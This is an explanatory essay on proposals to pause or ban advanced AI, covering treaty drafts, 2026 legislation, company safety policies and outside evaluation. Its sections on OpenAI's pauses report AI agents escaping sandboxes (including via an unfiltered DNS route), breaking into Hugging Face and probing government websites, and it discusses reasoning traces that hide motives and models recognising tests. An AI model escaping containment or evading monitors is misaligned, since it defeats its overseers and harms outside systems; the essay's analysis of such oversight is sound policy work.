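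Bill McKibben, who wrote mainly about genetic engineering, thought AGI research should stop and argued that societies have given up technologies before. His examples were China renouncing seafaring in the 1400s, Japan giving up firearms in the 1600s and, more recently, Western countries abandoning the pesticide DDT, ozone-damaging chemicals and genetically modified crops. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that Japan went on to fight in the Second World War, that China now has a navy and that American farmers grow modified crops widely. They added that DDT and the ozone-damaging chemicals had reasonable substitutes, which AGI probably lacks. They knew of no case in which people had permanently given up a general-purpose technology.

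Their reply is stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay. If McKibben's history is right, Japan went without firearms for far longer than the 38-year delay that gave humanity the best chance of survival in the earlier example.

The sociologist James Hughes objected that outlawing a technology only sends it to other countries. He also thought the ban on biological weapons was a poor precedent, because countries gave up the weapons but kept vaccine research, while AGI has no such clear line between safe and dangerous work.

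Others wanted to restrict hardware instead of research. Anthony Berglas proposed limiting the power of new processors and destroying existing ones, but he later stopped believing that anyone could do this effectively. The writer Gwern Branwen was more hopeful, because chip progress depends on a few expensive factories that nobody could build in secret. Later treaty proposals rely heavily on this fact.

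### Boards, a treaty and a "Nanny"

Regulators could also let most research continue and stop only the dangerous projects. Yampolskiy and a co-author suggested review boards like those that oversee medical research at universities. If a board found that a project was AGI research, it could supervise the project, limit its funding or ban it. The boards would also encourage work on safety. Richard Posner wanted a US law requiring a federal board to review research in dangerous fields and forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival.

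Grant Wilson's plan was possibly the most detailed, according to Sotala and Yampolskiy. Under a new treaty, if a body of experts agreed that there was a "reasonable level of concern" about AGI or another dangerous line of research, states would have to regulate the research or even prohibit it for a time. The treaty would also set up ethical oversight of researchers, monitoring for abuses and checks on scientific publications. The experts would have to agree, though they would not need to calculate a probability of catastrophe. AI experts seldom agree, and research would continue while they argued.

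Ben Goertzel proposed giving enforcement to a machine. His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, with access to powerful surveillance systems and control of a large force of robots. It would help abolish disease and poverty while preventing anyone from building dangerous technologies, including stronger AI. After a fixed period, it would hand over control to a more intelligent successor.

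The Nanny would have to gain its power ethically and then behave as its designers intended, and Goertzel acknowledged that both were doubtful. He also thought the Nanny might be harder to build than an AGI that rapidly improves itself. Sotala and Yampolskiy saw some promise in the idea, but they were unsure whether specifying the Nanny's goals would be any easier than specifying those of an AGI that acts freely. If it isn't easier, researchers would have to solve most of the safety problem before they could build the Nanny, which is meant to give them time to solve that problem.

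### Doubts about enforcement

Sotala and Yampolskiy collected many reasons to expect regulation to fail. A single country that refused to cooperate might cause a catastrophe, and limits in one country could encourage others to hurry. Several writers thought a secret AGI project would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. Goertzel and a co-author argued that nobody can draw a clear line between narrow AI and AGI, so a regulator would not know what to ban. Developers who thought the danger was exaggerated might obey only the letter of the law.

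Timing was another difficulty. Goertzel and his co-author thought governments might not act until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made it obvious to everyone that AGI was possible. Full AGI might follow soon afterwards, leaving too little time to negotiate a new kind of arms control, which takes years.

Carl Shulman was more optimistic and suggested that AI itself could help enforce a treaty. An AI inspector could have unlimited access to a country's secrets if its designers let it report nothing but violations. But the parties would have to trust the inspector, which again requires safe AI.

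Sotala and Yampolskiy nevertheless supported regulation in general, because countries have successfully regulated many technologies by international agreement and because an AGI arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes. They were also unsure that secrecy would be so easy, since advanced research tends to need large investments that others may notice. Events have since supported their doubt, as developers now train the strongest models on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which are much easier to find than a few programmers with ordinary computers.

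### From a six-month pause to a conditional ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked every AI lab to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the labs did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than thirty thousand people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

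No leading lab announced such a pause and no government imposed one. Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, that July. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), he has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. The letter made a pause a subject of public debate. But a better-known statement later that year called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority without asking for a delay.

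The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 was more demanding. It called for a prohibition, of no specified length, on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Tens of thousands of people soon signed it.

These conditions reverse the burden of proof in Wilson's treaty, which lets research continue until experts agree that it is dangerous. The Statement would stop development of superintelligence until experts agree that it is safe, so disagreement among them would prolong the ban. Even a design that every scientist trusted would fail the second condition if the public did not want it. The Statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met, or how.

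### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft of such a prohibition in November 2025. They would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. So their draft limits the computing used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

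| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, written consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The upper limit is about a third of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues considered close to the state of the art in August 2025. People could keep using such models, but nobody could build larger ones.

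To check compliance, governments would have to know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to declared sites open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. Running at full speed, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to reach the prohibited level, so owners of smaller clusters could keep them without posing much danger.

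Limits on computing lose their force if researchers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 operations, which needs no approval, would after little more than four years produce a model as capable as one that now takes 10^24. The treaty therefore also restricts four kinds of research:

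- better methods for training general-purpose AI;
- methods for spreading training across many small sites;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Scher and colleagues estimated that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. Auditors could work inside the riskiest organisations, and countries would offer asylum to people who reported violations. Still, research is harder to police than chips. Scher and colleagues conceded that a small group pursuing a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

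An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A country could ask to inspect a suspicious site at short notice, but the council would have to approve unanimously, so either power could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on spies, satellites and informants. Under the draft, both are expected to maintain their own intelligence efforts for this reason.

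If sanctions and other pressure failed, any party could sabotage a forbidden project or, as a last resort, destroy its hardware by military force. Other parties would promise not to treat this as an act of aggression, but a nuclear power might break that promise if its own data centre were bombed.

The treaty has no end date. As possible conditions for lifting it, Scher and colleagues suggest:

- a field of alignment research, which tries to give AI the intended goals, with years of successes behind it;
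- established agreement among experts that its methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology;
- a single development project that the whole world monitors.

Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and other countries could still attack any superintelligence project it started.

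Scher and colleagues believed the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but admitted that the political will did not exist. They also meant it to take effect before AI could automate AI research. Once a model can do that, its owner can improve AI just by running it, so governments have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. METR's findings about the pace of work at Anthropic suggest this point is close. A treaty signed now would probably need more intrusive checks than the draft contains.

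### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. It gives no probabilities, so the list cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good. The list is more useful for assessing particular proposals, and the draft treaty guards against some of the listed problems better than others.

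One danger is an overhang. If chips and algorithms keep improving while training stops, capabilities could jump when it resumes, and people would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems first. This objection applied to the 2023 letter. Suppose the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years and training efficiency triples every year. After a six-month halt to training alone, the same budget would buy about twice as much effective computing as it did before. The true figure would be lower if researchers need large training runs to discover better methods.

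Scher and colleagues avoid much of this problem by restricting research on algorithms and chips too. But their treaty lets factories keep making existing types of chip, so the world's stock would still grow. As a safeguard, inspectors would know where the large clusters were, and one monitored project would lead development afterwards. Destroying the chips would be more reliable, but they decided against it because people could no longer use present-day AI.

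A pause could also shift the work to less careful developers. Bostrom worries that projects would continue in secret, move to uncooperative countries or pass to the military under a national-security exemption. Supporters of a global ban largely agree with him about partial pauses. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. They therefore conclude that the halt must cover every country.

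The draft allows less intrusive monitoring of sensitive sites, because armies and intelligence agencies may not want inspectors in their data centres. A government would also be most likely to hide a forbidden project at these sites.

Bostrom also worries that the strict enforcement needed for a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. Governments would track chips, read training code and question scientists. Scher and colleagues accept that a regime could abuse these powers but think the present course is much worse, since between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. They would limit abuse through shared control, narrow powers and openness. Their comparison is fair if the alternative to the treaty is an unregulated race. But a government could instead require only safety tests before deployment. This would need less surveillance than the treaty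 and might still prevent a private company from seizing power, though it would do less to stop a secret project.

Supporters and critics disagree most about when to pause. Bostrom would wait until AGI exists, when he expects large gains in safety. If governments pause too early, people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse to try another. Unheeded warnings could also make people less willing to pause if no catastrophe follows. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system, so a government that waits for the ideal moment may miss it. Waiting to pause also lets more chips spread and gives states time to build secret facilities.

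Researchers may learn more from a month of work at a late stage, while a government may be more likely to succeed in stopping development at an early one. A country could prepare for a late pause by registering chips and training inspectors now, without halting development. Scher and colleagues propose a similar approach in stages, beginning with declarations and exchanges of information and ending with the full treaty. Starting early would also reduce the danger of an "AGI Sputnik" that leaves too little time to negotiate.

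A temporary ban might also never end. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. Ordinary impatience would explain the hesitation only if the swimmer discounted the future by about 50% a minute. Leaders might likewise postpone a launch each time the date arrived. A strict worldwide ban makes this more likely, because no country could go ahead on its own.

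Scher and colleagues prefer to prepare for a long halt and shorten it if safety research goes well. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Their draft treaty provides for a review every three years, but only the council can amend the treaty, and only by consensus. So either the United States or China could keep the ban in force after the other was satisfied that superintelligence was safe. A clause that ended the ban unless both countries renewed it would solve this problem, but then either could end the ban too soon by refusing to renew it.

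Some harms on Bostrom's list come from politics and would be hard to prevent by better drafting. A pause could cause a recession and make people more hostile to one another, or it could prolong the dangers of AI already in use. A campaign for a pause could turn some supporters violent or lead companies to unite against safety researchers. Bostrom adds that even a failed campaign might do good, for instance if governments offered more money for safety research as a compromise.

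He also describes a much smaller agreement. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were about to appear, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. This would need far less administration than the full treaty and would be less likely to become permanent. But it would give other countries time to catch up, and it would help only if researchers could make good use of a short delay.

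### Law and diplomacy in late 2026

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has sponsored two bills that would slow AI development. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the first, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), in March 2026. It would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. The sponsors call this "a reasonable pause" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The moratorium would limit the growth of computing power in the United States, but companies could keep training models in their existing data centres, and researchers could keep improving their methods.

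The second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, came in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. Companies would later need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). One of the events Sanders cited in support was an attack that summer on the AI company Hugging Face, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into the company's systems (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

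The ban covers AGI as well as superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people argue that the best existing models already qualify as AGI, so courts might have to decide whether the ban applies to products now on sale.

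The temporary pause would end once a new federal agency was running and had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Its length would therefore depend on how quickly officials could set up the agency, not on progress in safety research. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would lose much of its value after about six months. The bill tries to address this by directing the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

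Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, though President Trump, who had resisted calls for more oversight, could still veto the bill. Casar has since described a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the new Congress, Reason magazine reported in November. Such a ban might delay superintelligence considerably if companies need AI systems to do the research that leads to it, but regulators would have to distinguish an AI that improves its successors from one that helps programmers.

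Governments have agreed to or proposed several measures that do not include a delay. The White House accord of September is voluntary. The six companies that signed it had until the end of the year to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported on 3 December. In November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, which Britain would pursue as president of the G20 in 2027. Also in November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera. In the Paris Call, signed on 9 November, six countries and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web noted that the call sets no common limits on risk and that neither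 the United States nor China signed it.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on the date of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not law | Would ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until an agency has rules |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Not law | Would slow the growth of American computing power |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | None directly |
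| Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 | None in the proposal |
| United Nations framework | Requested within a year | Depends on what countries put in it |
| Paris Call | Signed by 16 countries and companies | None directly |

Only the two American bills would directly change when anyone may build something. The other measures could still help governments decide whether to pause development later, because auditors and shared incident reports would give them some of the information they need. An audit might also persuade a company to hold back a particular model. But none of the agreements signed so far requires a company to stop training, whatever an auditor finds.

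## What should make a developer stop or go on?

No agreement obliges an AI company to stop training, so whether it stops depends mostly on rules it has written for itself. These rules usually commit the company to halt work, add safeguards or hold a model back if a test or an incident reveals a certain danger, and they seldom contain dates.

Binder's model of launch dates helps explain the appeal of setting a condition for launch instead of a date. In its main example, two people who put today's risk at 50% and 90% would pick different dates, but both could agree to launch once the risk had fallen to 0.9%. If safety research went badly, the launch would move back without anyone renegotiating it. The drawback is that somebody has to measure the risk.

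Managers may also find it easier to accept a rule before they know which product it will delay. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised companies to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one and be prepared to pause if those safeguards are not in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that early company policies included conditions for halting development, along with plans to test models during training, before release and after release.

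### One threshold from end to end

A commitment of this kind needs a threshold, a test of whether a model has crossed it, a required response, someone to decide and someone to check. Anthropic's commitment on automated AI research has all five, though some are much firmer than others.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly caused in large part by automated research and likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling means making two years of ordinary progress in one. For example, if more chips and better methods together normally multiply effective computing power by nine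 in a year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 81.

There is no fixed test. Anthropic gave up prespecified evaluations in 2024, arguing that they might miss new risks, and its staff now weigh whatever evidence they have. In July 2026 the company clarified that the threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

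Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the most capable attackers;
- log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats;
- examine its models' behaviour and internal workings systematically;
- find ways around its own safeguards better than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- publish risk reports that at least one independent expert has reviewed.

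None of these is a halt. Anthropic sets out a stricter standard, under which a developer must argue convincingly that even a team backed by a powerful state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. The developer must also show that its own employees, including the chief executive, could not do so, and that the model's goals would not lead it to cause one. But Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry and declines to commit to it unilaterally.

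Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Both must approve the report if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger from other companies' AI.

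Outside review is required when a risk report covers a model past the threshold and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see almost everything, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to criticise the company.

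### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold

Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met this threshold. It based the judgement on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, METR had published its estimate that the company's pace had roughly doubled.

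The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

Meeting the threshold made the planned measures due, but it did not oblige Anthropic to pause. The company had already finished part of one measure. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, almost three months early. On 2 December Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current, so it had not rewritten the rules after meeting the threshold.

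If Anthropic had such a model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would have to delay until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. Clear evidence is hard to get because rivals keep their best models private. The clause also doesn't apply in a close race, when the models of competition suggest that companies will be most tempted to cut corners.

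### Three companies' rules

The table compares the main rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" are levels of dangerous capability, for example in hacking.

| Company | Training and internal use | Release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Must delay only in two situations that depend on rivals; reviews models before internal use | Publishes a risk analysis for any significantly more capable model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
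| OpenAI | A Critical capability requires safeguards during development; an unresolved security alert should lead to a pause | No release of a High capability until its risks are sufficiently reduced | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind | Tests for critical capabilities throughout a model's life and prepares plans for reducing the risk | No broad release without an approved safety case | Internal governance bodies |

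OpenAI has the clearest written rule about training. Its *Preparedness Framework* calls for safeguards on any model with a Critical capability, even if the company never intends to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, but executives can reject its advice. A board committee oversees the executives.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) centres on capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further precautions. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* summarises the rule on release and notes that some of the company's monitoring tools are still in development. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, welcomes the update's stronger security but finds its governance section thin, because the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

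Anthropic's commitment has changed the most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in 2023 the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The company dropped this unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

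Anthropic's reason was that if one careful company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It now promises to delay if it is clearly ahead, or if all its close competitors can show that they have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them. In other cases it "would strongly consider pausing", which leaves the decision to its executives.

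Other parts of the policy became stricter. The rewrite introduced regular risk reports and outside reviews, and Anthropic (2026) emphasised transparency and accountability when announcing it. In April the trust gained the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In July the company began requiring itself to disclose each redaction, but it stopped sharing fully unredacted reports with all staff who have ordinary clearance. At least 200 employees must still see them. Outsiders can therefore learn more about Anthropic's risks than in 2025, but the company has promised less about how it will respond.

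### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some training for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the pause to the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have a Critical ability to carry out cyberattacks.

Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its strongest models in research jobs where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed these jobs one by one. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for release. That pause had ended by the announcement on 18 August, but the largest planned training run and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold.

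OpenAI isolated its research computers more strictly and extended its monitoring. Detectors now examine a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, and OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

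Some of this monitoring relies on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research, some of it by Anthropic's scientists, in which this reasoning did not always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in this reasoning.

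On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had the Critical capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI took this as a reason to strengthen safeguards rather than abandon the release.

### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September an agent training on a search task got out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it was supposed to work in. After failing to reach a search engine directly, it found that the sandbox did not properly filter requests to DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used those requests to contact a public chatbot. 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, reported that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, and staff ended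 the training run two and a half hours after that.

The alert came well within the 30-minute target set in August. Staff took much longer to end the run than the half hour allowed for ruling out a false alarm, although they may have suspended the agent earlier.

On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October. Press coverage connected it with other incidents, in which agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites during the summer. OpenAI had disclosed those incidents a few hours before announcing the pause. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It named no test for meeting this condition, so only OpenAI could judge when it had done so.

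OpenAI blocked the DNS route at two separate layers. It decided not to restart the run in which the escape had happened, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. It planned to begin a new run with more alignment work, even though the old one already penalised such escapes.

By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was training its strongest models without live internet access and continually using them to test the containment. It had also built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. This would have saved little of the two and a half hours in September if staff spent most of that time deciding what to do. It may help more that a job now stops automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports.

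During the September pause, OpenAI also delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company needed to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI announced the delay at an awkward time, the day before its annual conference for software developers.

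Both pauses were short, and OpenAI used them mainly to repair particular faults, whereas Bostrom and Gan modelled pauses in which researchers spend months or years making AI safer in general. The models' behaviour also mattered more than their scores. An escape set off the September pause, and in August OpenAI considered the Hugging Face break-in alongside the evidence about Astra's abilities. A company that waits for incidents will learn about dangers that appear early and do limited damage, but it may have no chance to react to other dangers.

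### Keeping the strongest models inside

Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff had found the stronger models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

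Using a model only inside the company avoids some dangers. Criminals cannot trick a model into helping them if they have no access to it, and a company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than millions of customers. But Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. According to Anthropic's own policy, an AI that works inside an AI company may be able to influence how people train its successors and tamper with the evidence they use to judge whether those successors are safe.

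A company that uses its best model only for research keeps the benefit that matters most in a race, because its work speeds up while customers, rivals and governments see only weaker products. Withholding a model therefore slows development only if the company also limits what its own staff do with it. Fudenberg and Koh found that long delays before release can also make restraint between companies harder to sustain.

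Anthropic's rules require it to publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. Anthropic told Axios that it might slow down or hold back, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

### Arguing that a model is safe

Companies increasingly want to replace lists of tests with safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already use them in other industries where failures can kill. A safety case requires the developer to show why the evidence is sufficient, instead of waiting for someone else to find a danger.

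In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because AI's behavior at each new level of capability is harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) illustrates such an argument. Its case about misaligned models rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is very unlikely. Four kinds of evidence support the claim about hidden misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, details of the training process, and an assessment of the models' behaviour.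 Anthropic thinks some of this evidence makes such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. As an invented example, if the odds of hidden misalignment start out even and each of the four pieces of evidence cuts them to a fifth, the probability falls to about 0.2%. If a single mistake made all four worth only as much as one, the probability would be about 17%. One possible mistake of this kind, which Anthropic lists as a limitation, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but a review by Anthropic's own model adds little reassurance if the question is whether that model can be trusted.

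### What tests can rule out

Even with honest test results, it is hard to tell a moderate risk from a low one, as Bostrom found in his model of testing before a launch. If a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, as he assumed, fourteen passes in a row rule out a 20% risk with 95% confidence. Ruling out a risk above the 0.9% in Binder's example takes more than 330 passes in a row. Researchers cannot run a test whose failure is a real catastrophe, so they have to look for smaller failures and guess how those relate to catastrophic ones.

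Rare failures are easy to miss. According to 北京商报, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three, or about one in 47,000, in which models had escaped from badly configured sandboxes. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have had only a 2% chance of including an escape. The two companies whose systems were affected had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

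Developers' best reply is that they no longer depend on tests alone. They also monitor models during training and use, limit what the models can reach, and stop work when something goes wrong. These measures help with failures that people can see and reverse, but they are less effective against a model that can hide what it is doing, which is also where tests are least effective.

### Rules written by those they bind

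A company that sets its own threshold can change it. Anthropic revised the definition of automated research in April and again in July, four months before it announced that it had met the threshold. It described the April revision as mostly clarification, and the November announcement is some evidence that it would not always change the definition to avoid meeting the threshold. But by November the policy no longer required a pause when the threshold was met, so the announcement had much milder consequences for the company than it would have had under an unconditional promise to pause.

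Companies can also excuse themselves by pointing to their competitors. Suppose three companies each create an independent 10% risk of catastrophe, for a total risk of about 27%. If one withdrew, 19% would remain, so each can argue that most of the danger comes from the others. Anthropic's policy allows this kind of argument, but the company must then compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to promote regulation.

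Developers answer that this is a reason for common rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for joint action among AI companies, backed by government measures that change their incentives. The company later proposed limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company has not yet specified the first limit or what would count as passing. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) likewise wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

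Developers already have some legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's AI Act. It mainly covers the company's released models, and covers only some risks from models used internally.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can check a company's judgement if they see enough. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. These groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

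METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows why this is useful. METR concluded that the company had understated how much AI was accelerating its research, and a few days later Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. Transluce had earlier reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote about it.

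Anthropic compared the METR staff to examiners who work inside banks. But bank examiners report to a regulator that can close a bank or order it to change its practices. METR can publish its disagreement, and the board or the public may act on it, but Anthropic's executives still decide whether training continues. Outside reviewers also receive the company's risk reports late. Anthropic sends them within a week of submitting the reports to the board and the trust, and by then the chief executive has usually approved them. The company hopes outside reviews will be finished before the board and trust conduct theirs, and says it may later require this.

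## What do developers owe the people they put at risk?

Executives at AI companies decide whether to launch a system, and outsiders can comment but can rarely stop them. Most businesses work this way, but this arrangement is harder to defend when the product might kill people who have never bought it or even heard of it.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares such a company to a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it begins to lift and asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse, but the driver at least asks. The comparison understates the possible benefits of AI, which might give people far more than five minutes. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery is better on that point, but a surgeon also needs the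 patient's consent.

Suppose a company could launch a superintelligence today with a 5% risk of killing everyone, and nobody outside the company had agreed to the launch. If it went well, people could expect to live another 1,400 years instead of 40, as in Bostrom's models. Each further year of safety work would cut the risk by a tenth.

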